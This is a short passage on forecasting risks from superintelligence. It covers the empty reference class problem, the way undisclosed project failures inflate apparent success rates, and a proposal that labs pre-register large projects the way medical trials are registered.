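Nobody has built superintelligence, so its reference class is empty. Fusion power has the same problem, and Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to compare the first fusion plants with other projects that were similarly new and complex. AI forecasters could do the same, though they would first have to decide what counts as similar. They also can't use past projects to estimate the probability of a danger that nobody has thought of.

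Some failures may be missing from the records. Cantarelli and colleagues note that private companies may not want to give competitors or governments sensitive information about their projects. An AI lab has the same reason for secrecy, and may also fear lawsuits or a fall in its share price. If companies disclose every success but only half of their failures, a true success rate of 25 percent will look like 40 percent.

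Governments could reduce this problem by requiring labs to register large projects at the start, as medical researchers register trials. The register would include projects that labs later abandoned, so researchers would know how many had been started, just as Wald knew how many aircraft had set out.
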